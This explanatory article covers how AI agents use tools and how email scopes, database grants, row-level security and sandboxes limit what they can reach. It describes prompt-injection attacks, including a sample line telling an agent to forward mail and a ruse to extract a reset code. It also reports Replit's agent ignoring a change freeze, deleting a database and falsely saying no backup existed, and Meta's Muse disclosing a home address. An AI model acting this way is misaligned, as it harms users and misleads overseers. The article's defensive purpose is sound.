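# Tool access in AI agents: what a model can reach, how permissions limit it, and why developers disclose so little

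## How a language model acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can, for example, search a mailbox, query a database or run a program. A language model alone only produces text, so it can draft an apology to a customer but cannot send it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as the use of AI models that work with computer systems on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool here is an operation outside the model, such as sending an email, that the model can request. What an agent can leak, damage or spend depends on which tools it has and what those tools will do when called.

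Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent with an ordinary setup. The agent reads the mail customers send to the support address, looks up their orders in a database, updates an order when a customer needs a refund or a new delivery address, and sends replies. It also has a command line, a text interface for starting programs on a computer, because some requests call for a small script, such as one that converts an attached file or adds up the refunds on a long order. Nobody at the shop reads the messages first.

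### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that order 48213 has not arrived. The model cannot open the order database directly. It works through a harness, which is ordinary software that provides the model with tools, executes its calls to them and returns the results.

The harness begins by describing the tools. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page of developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, requires three things of a definition: a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts. A definition for looking up an order might read:

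```json
{
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "description": "Returns the status, items and delivery address of one order. Use it when a customer asks about an order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, e.g. 48213"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The harness sends this definition along with the customer's message and the shop's standing instructions, and Anthropic's service combines the definitions and instructions into one prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent page for the GPT models, describes the same procedure and notes that the definitions take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The model therefore receives the tool as text, while the code behind it stays with the developer.

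The model then generates its output. Where the instructions and the message call for a lookup, that output contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "48213" }
}
```

The call is text in an agreed format, and nothing happens in the database until other software acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

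Next the harness checks the tool's name and the arguments. It can reject a name that is not on its list, as OpenAI's sample code does by raising an error, and it can compare the arguments with the schema. Vendors will guarantee that the arguments match. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting under which the arguments always fit the schema and the name always belongs to a real tool. These checks cover only form, so strict mode lets through order 48214, which belongs to somebody else, as well as order 48213. The shop has to write the code that checks whether this customer may learn about an order.

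If the call passes, the harness runs the query using a credential (a token, key or password) that makes the database accept the request. The model doesn't need access to the credential, because it only produces a name and an order number, and the harness sends the query.

Finally, the harness adds the result to the model's context, labelled with the identifier of the call that produced it. The harness returns errors the same way. If a call lacks its order number, the harness can return a message that names the missing argument. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. Once the order's status is in context, the model generates again. It may call a second tool to reply to the customer, or a third to correct the address. The loop continues until the model produces output without a tool call or reaches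 a limit.

OpenAI describes essentially the same cycle in five steps. A more important difference is where a tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and a code-running service, on its own servers, and one request from the shop can trigger several searches before any answer comes back. The shop's harness takes no part in these searches, so a check written into the harness cannot stop one before it runs.

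### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The shop can install a connector instead of writing every tool itself. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service such as Gmail or a customer database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools to an agent. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls MCP the dominant standard and reports that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits.

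An agent uses a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server mainly through two kinds of request, one to get the list of tools the server offers and one to call a tool from that list. A developer who adds an MCP server to an agent therefore takes on tools that somebody else named and described, and the list can change later. The MCP specification allows but does not require a server to shorten the list to match the caller's credential, so that the agent sees only the tools within its scopes, the named sets of operations that the credential permits. Whatever the list contains, the server must validate inputs and control access. Under the specification, the agent's side must also distrust annotations, which are a server's descriptions of how its own tools behave, unless the server is trustworthy, because a tool labeled "read-only" may still write data.

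### Tools, data and permissions

An agent's access depends on its tools, the data each tool exposes, and the permissions each tool's credential carries, but people often list only the tools. The support agent shows how poorly the three can match if a developer sets it up in a hurry.

| Tool offered to the model | Data the tool exposes | What the credential permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Every message in the support mailbox | Reading and deleting all mail |
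| Send reply | The address book | Sending to any address |
| Look up order | One order at a time, with name and address | Reading and changing every table |
| Update order | The order it changes | Reading and changing every table |
| Run script | Files on the server that runs the script | Everything the server account may do |

Each column can change independently of the others. If the developer removes the update tool, the model can no longer request changes to orders through it, but the lookup tool still connects with a credential that could rewrite the whole database. If the developer omits the delivery address from the lookup result, the agent exposes less data even though its list of tools is the same. If the developer makes the database credential read-only, the update tool remains in the model's context and the model may still call it, but the database refuses the change. *Rethinking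 Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between the first column and the last, explaining that a tool's availability shows what an agent can invoke, while authorization determines what it is allowed to do. The survey adds that permission at one point does not carry over to the next, so an agent with access to a document is not automatically authorized to send it to anyone.

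The three together determine an agent's reach, which is everything it could read, change or send with its present tools and credentials, whether or not it ever does. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, using the word "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. Reach is wider because it includes what an agent can get at indirectly, for instance by running a script that finds a password in a file. It also differs from the "authority" of formal models because it depends on what the agent can do, not on what it is entitled to do. If a misconfigured tool returns other customers' orders, those orders are within the agent's reach even though nobody meant to allow it.

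Two agents can run on the same model and have entirely different reach. Replacing the support agent's model with a better one does not change what the agent can access, though the better model may use that access more sensibly or more inventively. The model also cannot reliably report its own reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes authority delegated by a user from authority that comes with the agent's own identity, and observes that both are fixed when issued and invisible to the part of the system that plans. A shop owner who asks the agent what it can access will get, at best, an accurate summary of the tool definitions.

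Small changes to a tool's design can limit what a model can reach without changing the model or the credential. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in an argument whose value their software already has. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number and the refund tool should take no arguments. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because the model can't specify another customer's order.

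### Prompt injection

Anyone can write to the support address, and their message enters the model's context. Conventional programs can keep commands and data in separate inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent instead holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material in a single context, with only textual separators between them. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. A complaint about a late parcel might end with a line telling the agent to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address.

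*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several defences that developers use, including training models to give trusted instructions more weight, and concludes that they reduce the risk without removing it. It also cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate today, but agents still have the underlying weakness, a context that mixes instructions with data.

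Telling a model to ignore every instruction in an email would not work either, because its job often includes acting on new instructions. The support agent should carry out a customer's emailed request such as "Please send it to my sister's address instead." Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a legitimate change of task by where the text came from and how much it would change. A customer may redirect her own parcel but not the shop's mail. Software has trouble making this distinction because an agent often lacks reliable information about where a passage came from.

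*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do harm through the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore not prevent this harm. For example, a customer might give a shop's agent a stranger's order number. The number is not a command, but the agent follows the shop's own rules, looks up the order and sends the customer the stranger's address.

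### Least privilege, and why agents make it harder

Nobody can guarantee what a model will do with hostile text, so much of the protection has to come from limiting what the model can reach. The governing rule is that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included this rule, called least privilege, among their design principles in 1975. It limits the damage from mistakes and attacks but does not prevent them.

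A developer can apply least privilege to an ordinary program by reading its code to see which permissions it needs. A program that prints invoices every night, for example, reads the same two tables and writes to the same printer each time. An agent has no such fixed list. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that agents "choose what to request", whereas least privilege presumes that somebody knows the needed permissions beforehand. They give the example of an agent that could draft a report from approved records itself or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly matched the second plan would still be excessive, because the agent could draft the report without disclosing the records. A permission can also be too broad for its purpose. They note that the right to send mail does not specify which mail the agent may send.

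Christodorescu and colleagues describe a smaller case. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written a policy allowing just those actions before the user typed the request. The user then asks the agent to summarise the same issue as well. The permissions have to change, but the context already holds text from the page, some of which an attacker may have written. Wiping the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

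An agent is useful because it can take an unforeseen route, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Models do not reliably compensate by choosing less privileged tools when those would do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

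*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers a reason for optimism. It argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could issue an employee new ones for every task, but an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions as it assigns the work. It adds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable the model, which is sound provided no other tool leads to the same data. The argument for task-based permissions is strongest where a trusted employee writes the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may obtain broader permissions than anyone intended, and in the support agent's case the customer writes part of the prompt.

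*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates least privilege to mean that an agent's permissions should fit its current task, adjust as the task evolves, and widen only with explicit authorization. This is awkward for the shop because the agent must read a message to learn whether it calls for a lookup or a refund. By then, a stranger's text is already in the context from which the model will request the refund.

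## Email and database access

The support agent uses its mailbox and order database through fixed lists of operations, such as searching for a message or changing a delivery address. A developer can allow or refuse each operation, which isn't possible with a command line. How specific these permissions can be depends on the service. Gmail offers developers fourteen permission scopes, none of which limits who may receive a message. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can restrict a program to four fields in one customer's record if someone configures it to.

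### What an agent can do with a mailbox

The support mailbox holds private data, because customers write to it about their addresses, payments and sometimes illnesses. It also receives text from strangers, which sometimes contains a prompt injection. Because the agent can reply, the mailbox is also an outward channel, meaning a tool or side effect through which data can leave the shop's systems.

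Access to email alone can be enough for an attacker to steal private information through an agent. Suppose the shop has an account with a parcel company, registered under the support address. The attacker asks the parcel company to reset the password, and the company emails a six-digit code to the shop. The attacker then writes to the shop as a customer with a late order, and asks the agent to quote the code from the parcel company's latest message so that the delivery can go ahead. If the agent can search the whole mailbox and send replies, it can find the code and send it to the attacker. Gmail would allow both the search and the reply, because the shop's credential permits them.

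Sending email can do harm even when the agent discloses nothing. The agent's messages come from the shop's own address, so they pass the checks that receiving mail servers run to catch forged senders. If an attacker gets the agent to send customers an invoice with a new bank account number, the customers have good reason to believe it.

### Gmail's scopes

When an app connects to a Gmail account, the user sees the scopes it requests and approves them. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scopes their app needs. The following scopes matter most for an agent that handles mail.

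| Gmail scope | Reading | Drafting | Sending | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Headers and labels, no message text | No | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | All messages and settings | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| `gmail.modify` | All messages | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
| `mail.google.com` (full access) | All messages | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

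A cautious shop might want the agent to draft replies for staff to check and send. But every Gmail scope that lets a program create drafts also lets it send email, including the scope for add-ons, which are small programs that a person opens inside Gmail. The nearest substitute is `gmail.insert`, which lets a program add emails to the mailbox. The agent could file its suggested reply as an ordinary message, and someone could copy the text into a real one. But the same scope would let a program insert a message that appears to come from the shop's owner, and staff might act on it. It is simpler to keep the drafts out of Gmail by having the harness show the suggested text on the shop's own page. A member of staff can then send it with a credential that the agent has no access to.

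No Gmail scope limits recipients, so a credential that lets the agent answer one customer also lets it write to anyone with an email address. Read access is nearly as broad. `gmail.readonly` opens the whole mailbox, including mail from years before the shop had an agent, and `gmail.metadata` hides the text of messages but still shows who wrote to whom. The add-on scopes are narrower because they let a program view messages only while a person is using it, so they don't work for an agent that answers mail overnight.

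Gmail's permissions make a fine distinction only for deletion. With `gmail.modify`, an agent can move messages to the trash, from which the shop can retrieve them for thirty days. Only the full-access scope lets it skip the trash, and Google tells developers to request that scope only if they need immediate, permanent deletion. But Google's *Restricted Scopes*, a list in the company's help pages, also includes under full access any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, which are older protocols for fetching and sending mail. A connector built on one of these has permission to delete mail permanently, even if it only reads messages.

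The `gmail.settings.basic` scope, which covers mail settings and filters, also deserves suspicion. An agent with this scope could create a filter that sends every message from one customer to the trash. The filter would keep working after the shop revoked the agent's credential, so the shop would have to find and remove it by hand.

Google classifies Gmail scopes by how much of a user's data they expose, which can mislead someone setting up an agent. Sending mail is "sensitive", while viewing headers and labels is "restricted", a stricter class in which an app that stores the data on servers must go through a security assessment. That ranking suits a conventional app, where the main worry is a company collecting people's mail. An agent with only `gmail.send` cannot read mail, but it may have customers' records in its context from another source, and it can email them out.

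A developer who has picked the right scope may still end up with a wider one. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the user forum of the automation tool n8n, a user who wanted read-only access could sign in only after granting every permission on the screen. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential automatically adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`, and suggested writing a custom credential that lists only the read-only scope. These are users' reports about one connector, which may have changed since. Developers can catch extra permissions by comparing the consent screen with what the agent is supposed to do before approving it.

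Wei and Xiong describe this failure as a loss in translation. A correct policy, such as one allowing the agent to send a particular summary to Alice, becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid.

### What a filter has to add

Software between the model and Gmail has to enforce the rule about Alice. For the shop, a good start is a reply tool whose only argument is the text of the reply. The harness can fill in the recipient from the conversation it is handling. Gmail accepts an outgoing message as one block of text that includes the To, Cc and Bcc lines. If the model writes that block, a filter has to search it for every form an address might take, whereas a filter that builds the block itself needs only one address, which it can look up.

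A sender can forge the address a message comes from, and can also ask for replies to go to a different address. The filter could use the email address in the order record instead. An impostor who writes in a customer's name then receives nothing, and the real customer receives an unexpected email about a parcel. Some honest customers will write from a work address and get the reply in their personal account. The shop may accept this inconvenience for messages that contain personal details, and reply to the sender's address for everything else.

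The tool should also filter what the agent can read. If it returns only the conversation in progress, the attack on the parcel company's account fails, because the code is in a different conversation. The shop can also limit what the mailbox holds. If it holds only thirty days of support mail, the agent cannot leak a complaint from 2019, whatever its credential permits. Labeling messages as answered requires `gmail.modify`, but a developer can avoid that scope by keeping the list of answered messages in the shop's own records. The agent can then run on `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`.

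An email agent can also get caught in a reply loop, a failure that involves no attacker or secret. If the agent answers a customer whose account sends an automatic holiday notice, the notice arrives as a new message and the agent answers that too. The two systems can keep replying to each other all night. Automatic replies usually carry a header that identifies them, so a filter can drop them. Limiting the agent to one reply per incoming message from a person stops most of the remaining loops.

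None of this works if the agent can get the credential another way. If the Gmail token is in a file the agent's scripts can read, a script can call Gmail directly and send anything to anyone. The filter should therefore run as a separate program, under an account whose files the agent cannot open.

The hardest thing to filter is the content of a reply to the right person. Software can compare the outgoing text with the shop's records and stop a message that contains someone else's postal address or order number. It will miss paraphrases, as well as accurate information about the right transaction that the agent should not have disclosed.

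### The Muse case

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, an AI agent Meta had announced earlier that month, sell his computer keyboard. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, with a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Muse handled the messages on Facebook Marketplace, which is similar to handling email because strangers write in and the agent answers from the owner's account.

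Within a day, a buyer was standing outside Robb's house late at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had agreed to a price and a pickup, and had given the buyer Robb's home address when he asked for it. When the buyer arrived, Muse messaged him, "Yep, I'm here!" According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Robb learned of all this only when Muse told him afterwards, and he then told it to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

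It is unclear whether Muse broke a rule. David Singleton of Meta's AI division publicly replied to Robb that he had been in touch to investigate. He added that when Meta looked into similar reports, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood notes that this does not explain what happened to Robb, but that Robb's screenshots do not prove Muse exceeded its permissions either. Three weeks later, Sataua wrote that Meta had contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong, but did not report a cause.

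The answer matters more for deciding whom to blame than for designing a mail tool. Neither account contains any sign of prompt injection. The buyer asked an ordinary question, and he would have needed the address for any pickup at the house. A limit on recipients would have let the message through, because Muse was supposed to be talking to him. Sending the address was harmful because Robb had not yet agreed to be at home. A permission to message buyers cannot include that condition, but a filter could withhold the home address until the seller had confirmed a time. Such a filter would not have caught the false message that Robb was there, which contained no private data.

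The shop faces a similar decision whenever someone emails to ask where a parcel went and says he is collecting it for his sister. The agent may have permission to read the address and to reply, but whether it should include the address depends on facts about the family that are in neither Gmail nor the order database.

### What a database can restrict

The order database keeps its data in tables. In the customer table, each row is one customer and each column is one kind of fact, such as a name or telephone number. A program that connects to the database logs in under a role, an account with its own permissions. A grant gives a role permission for one kind of operation on a table or on particular columns. PostgreSQL has separate grants for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows. The role that creates a table owns it and can do all of these things, as well as remove the table and everything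 in it.

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customers and records twelve facts about each, so the table holds 2.4 million values. The support agent needs four of the twelve columns, for one customer at a time. But the developer set it up in a hurry and gave it the owner's credential because it was already in the configuration file.

| What the agent's credential and tool allow | Rows × columns | Values within reach | Changes and deletion |
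|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's credential | 200,000 × 12 | 2,400,000 | All of them |
| Reading the whole table | 200,000 × 12 | 2,400,000 | None |
| Reading four columns | 200,000 × 4 | 800,000 | None |
| Reading the current customer's row | 1 × 12 | 12 | None |
| Reading four columns of that row | 1 × 4 | 4 | None |

Developers usually think first of making the credential read-only, but this does not reduce the exposure of private data. Restricting the columns divides the exposure by three, while restricting the rows divides it by 200,000. This count is crude because a bank account number matters more than a preferred language, and leaving the account number column out of a grant protects every customer's number. But for an agent that serves one person at a time, restricting the rows provides most of the reduction.

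PostgreSQL can restrict both. Grants take care of the columns. For the rows it offers row-level security, a feature that attaches a condition to a table and applies it to every query by the roles it covers. The last line of the table could look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, email, delivery_address)
  ON customers TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

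CREATE POLICY current_customer ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

The grant lists the four columns. The policy limits the role to rows whose customer number equals `shop.customer_id`, a setting that the harness fills in when it opens a conversation. If the agent queries all customers, the database returns only one. If it queries a telephone number, the database returns an error. If the harness fails to fill in the setting, the query fails, which is much safer than returning every customer.

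The harness should match the message to a customer and then supply the customer number, as with the order number for a refund. If the model supplied the number, each call would still return four values, but the agent could look up every customer in turn. It could then reach 800,000 values and, at one call a second, read them all in about 56 hours.

A model that writes its own queries could also bypass the policy, because any role can change a setting such as `shop.customer_id`. The model could set it to another customer's number and run the query again. A lookup tool with a fixed query doesn't let the model change the setting. A developer who wants the agent to write its own queries needs to tie the customer to something the agent cannot change, such as a temporary role for one conversation.

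A view can also narrow what a role can read. It is a stored query that other programs can use like a table, and it can combine tables or disguise values. The shop could create a view of orders from the past ninety days that shows only the last digits of each telephone number, and grant the agent access to that view alone. A view can bypass row-level security, though, because by default PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner. If the owner of the customers table created the view, the row policy does not apply, and the agent sees every customer. PostgreSQL versions since 2022 have an option that makes a view use the caller's permissions instead.

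Row policies don't apply to some credentials. PostgreSQL exempts administrators and any role with a bypass attribute, and it exempts a table's owner unless somebody has switched that exemption off. Companies that host PostgreSQL databases add their own keys, such as Supabase's secret key for servers, which bypasses row-level security by design. A developer can therefore write a correct policy and test it with the right role, but the policy has no effect if the agent connects with the owner's credential or the server key. The only reliable test is to log in with the agent's actual credential and try to retrieve somebody else's record.

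Database permissions cannot verify that the person writing is really customer 7,312, so the four values are only as safe as the shop's way of matching messages to customers. They also cannot control a value once it is in the model's context. The database returns whatever people have typed into it, so a customer can put an instruction to the agent in the delivery notes at checkout, and the agent will read it weeks later in what looks like the shop's own data.

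### Reading, updating and deleting

The support agent needs more than read-only access because it has to correct delivery addresses and record refunds. The developer can let it update only the delivery address column in the orders table, and a row policy can restrict changes to the current customer's unshipped orders. For refunds, the developer can store a small function in the database that takes the amount from the order and cannot run twice for the same order. The agent's role can then call that function without having permission to edit refunds directly. Gmail's scopes offer no comparable limits. With these restrictions, the most harm an injected instruction can do to the table is to refund or redirect an order that the customer could have asked about anyway. A thief could still profit from that, and the database cannot check whether a parcel really went missing.

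Deletion is easier to decide. Nothing in the agent's job requires it, so the developer should not grant permission to delete. But permission to update can be nearly as destructive. In SQL, the language of database queries, an update command without a condition applies to every row, so an agent that leaves out the condition could give 200,000 customers the same address. The row policy prevents this. The shop can undo smaller mistakes with a history table, where the database saves each old value before a change, as long as the agent's role cannot write to that table.

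Developers tend to worry more about an agent deleting data than reading it, perhaps because they notice a deletion at once. A company with good backups can recover from a deletion in an afternoon, but as Wei and Xiong point out, revoking read access does not recall information already released. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto gave Sataua the example of an agent with access to a credit card account. It can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and withdrawing the access later does not undo that.

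Software developers also keep production data, the live records that a business depends on, separate from test data, which can be lost without harm. An agent that builds or repairs software should work with test data. The support agent needs production data because that is where its customers' orders are, but the shop can use invented customer records while it is still trying the agent out. Copying the real table into the test database would protect the original from deletion, but it would give the agent two places to leak the data from instead of one.

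### Replit's deleted database

The best-known failure to keep development and production data apart occurred in July 2025 at Replit, a company whose agent builds web applications from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an application. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the German technology news site heise, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production, so any change the agent made to the database during development also changed the live data.

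Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Standing instructions in a file also required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show each one first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, a command that in such projects usually makes the database's tables match the definitions in the program's code, and the contents of the database were lost. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to heise, Lemkin later described the incident as less serious. He said that the data were real but the application was a demonstration, and that the incident had lost him about 100 hours of work.

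The agent then told him that no backup existed and that nobody could reverse the deletion. Both statements were false, and the data was restored from a backup. SaaStr, the account from Lemkin's own company, reports that the wrong answer nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. A person who asks an agent whether it has destroyed something should check the answer against another source.

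The agent's permissions explain the damage better than its statement that it had "panicked", which news reports emphasized. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation in its context, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and SaaStr reports that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one. If the agent's credential had been read-only, the database would have rejected the command even if the model ignored the freeze.

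Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, drew much the same conclusion. He said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025). He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent can edit the development database but not the production database. The agent reads production data through a replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes.

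This is a sound fix for deletion, but it does not prevent disclosure. For most applications the agent can still read the live data, so if the shop had built its order system on Replit, the agent could still reach the 2.4 million values. Changes to the database's structure also still pass from development to production. If the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the application removes it from the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves. When a column is renamed, the system drops its data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

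Separation also depends on which credential each program holds. On Replit's older infrastructure, copying a project also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy, and their published versions all used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026. The current protection covers the production database that Replit manages. A user can still store a credential for another database in the project's secrets, where the agent can find it and presumably do whatever it permits.

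## Command execution

A command line has no fixed list of operations, unlike the support agent's mail and database tools. It runs any program the agent names, with any arguments the agent supplies, including programs the agent has written itself. The shop meant it for converting attachments and adding up refunds, but its definition includes neither job, only a single argument that takes a line of text.

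The operating system limits what an agent can do through a command line. It runs every program under an account and checks that account's permissions whenever the program opens a file. When the agent runs a program, the harness starts it, and the program normally has the same permissions as the harness. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, as of September 2026, warns developers that code written by an agent can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. The agent can therefore reach anything the account can read, change or contact, including any passwords and keys stored on the machine.

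### One script on two machines

Suppose a customer who ordered for a whole office sends the shop a spreadsheet in an old format. The agent writes a ten-line script to convert it and runs the script from the command line.

If the agent runs on an employee's laptop, the script runs with the employee's permissions. It can open her documents, the key she uses to log in to the shop's web server, and the configuration file with the database owner's password. It can send what it finds to any address on the internet. The row policy limits the lookup tool to four values about the current customer, but a script that logs in with the owner's password can read all 2.4 million. The operating system allows all of this by design, because the employee is permitted to do it and the system cannot distinguish her actions from her agent's.

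The shop could instead run the script in a container, an isolated environment that has its own files but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the harness might use this command:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 -v /srv/jobs/48213:/job \
  converter python3 /job/convert.py
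```

The container holds Python, a conversion library and one folder with the customer's spreadsheet and the script. It has no network connection. The script can write only to that folder and a temporary one, it doesn't run as an administrator, and Docker deletes the container when the script ends. The script can still produce a wrong file or run for too long, but it can't do much else. The harness has to issue this command itself and let the model supply only the script. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that a program with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host.

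The container restricts only the script running inside it. The mail and database tools keep their own credentials, and the script's output enters the model's context, so the agent can email that output.

### Lists of permitted commands

Permitting only certain programs by name is a weak way to restrict an agent that runs directly on a laptop, because it is hard to tell from a program's name what it will do. An agent allowed to run Python can run any Python script, including one it has just written. Build tools and package managers run commands in a project's files, so their effects depend on those files. The command that emptied Jason Lemkin's database at Replit began with `npm`, which almost any list of permitted programs for a web project would include.

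Whether a command is safe also depends on its arguments. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a cautious setting under which Codex, the company's coding agent, runs only known-safe read operations without the user's approval. Commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, may or may not qualify, because some destroy work and some options change where Git writes or how it is configured. A list that covered every argument of every program would be enormous, and an update to any of the programs could make it wrong.

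Lists are still useful for preventing accidents and for narrow exceptions. When one command has to run outside Codex's usual limits, OpenAI recommends a rule that matches the command's opening words, rather than widening the limits for everything. But such a rule checks a command only before it runs. According to University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also checks its permission rules before a tool starts, while the kernel enforces file limits on commands for as long as they run, whatever they do.

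Christodorescu and colleagues give a reason to prefer the second kind of limit to a model's judgement. Even if a model correctly refuses access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the inputs it fails to refuse.

### Accounts and folders

The simplest firm limit is to run the agent under a separate account that owns little besides a work folder. The operating system then prevents the agent from opening the employee's private files, stopping her programs or changing system settings. But somebody has to share each file the agent needs and install its software. The account must not be an administrator's, because an administrator can undo most of these limits. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, as of November 2026, Claude Code will not start under the administrator account on Linux and macOS if the user has switched off its approval prompts. A separate account does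 not normally restrict network access, and the agent can still read any file that other accounts have left open to everyone.

A sandbox sets finer limits within one account by restricting which files, programs and network addresses a process can use. Claude Code and Codex both build their sandboxes from operating system features, so the restrictions also cover any program that a command starts. The two tools have different defaults on a user's own computer.

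| | Claude Code's command sandbox, May 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on | By the user | By default |
| Commands can write to | The working folder and its subfolders | The working folder and temporary folders, except Git's records and Codex's settings |
| Commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer, unless the user restricts it |
| Commands can contact | Approved domains, with a prompt for each new one | Nothing |

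Write limits protect the user's other projects and guard against changes that could cause harm later. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, advises treating changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive, because another tool or person may later run those files outside the sandbox. This is a good reason for Codex to keep some folders read-only inside a project it can otherwise edit. However, write limits also make ordinary tools fail when they try to save settings or temporary data outside the permitted folders. The user can allow writes to more folders, but each exception also lets the agent change files in more places.

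Both products restrict reading much less than writing by default, so a command may be able to open keys that have nothing to do with the project. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer however the user configured it. By July, OpenAI was documenting permission profiles, still in beta, that can deny reading. A developer who uses Codex to maintain the shop's website could write this one:

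```toml
default_permissions = "shop-website"

[permissions.shop-website]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop-website.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.shop-website.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from Codex's usual write limits, blocks access to the rest of the disk, and then allows the system files that common programs need. It also blocks `.env` files, where web projects often store passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for those files before the sandbox starts, and only as deep as the profile specifies, so a password file in a deeper folder may stay readable. Under this profile, the agent cannot test any part of the website that needs the passwords. Given Duke's finding, the developer should check that the profile works. Codex has a command that runs any program inside the sandbox,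 so the developer can use it to try opening a blocked file.

### Network access and secrets

Without a network connection, a script cannot send data out or download another program. Anthropic warns that limits on file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change system files may be able to restore its own network access.

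Cutting off the network reduces an agent's usefulness more than any of the file limits do, because programmers constantly download packages, read documentation and call test services. The cloud version of Codex partly addresses this with two phases. A setup phase can use the network to install what the project needs, and then the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

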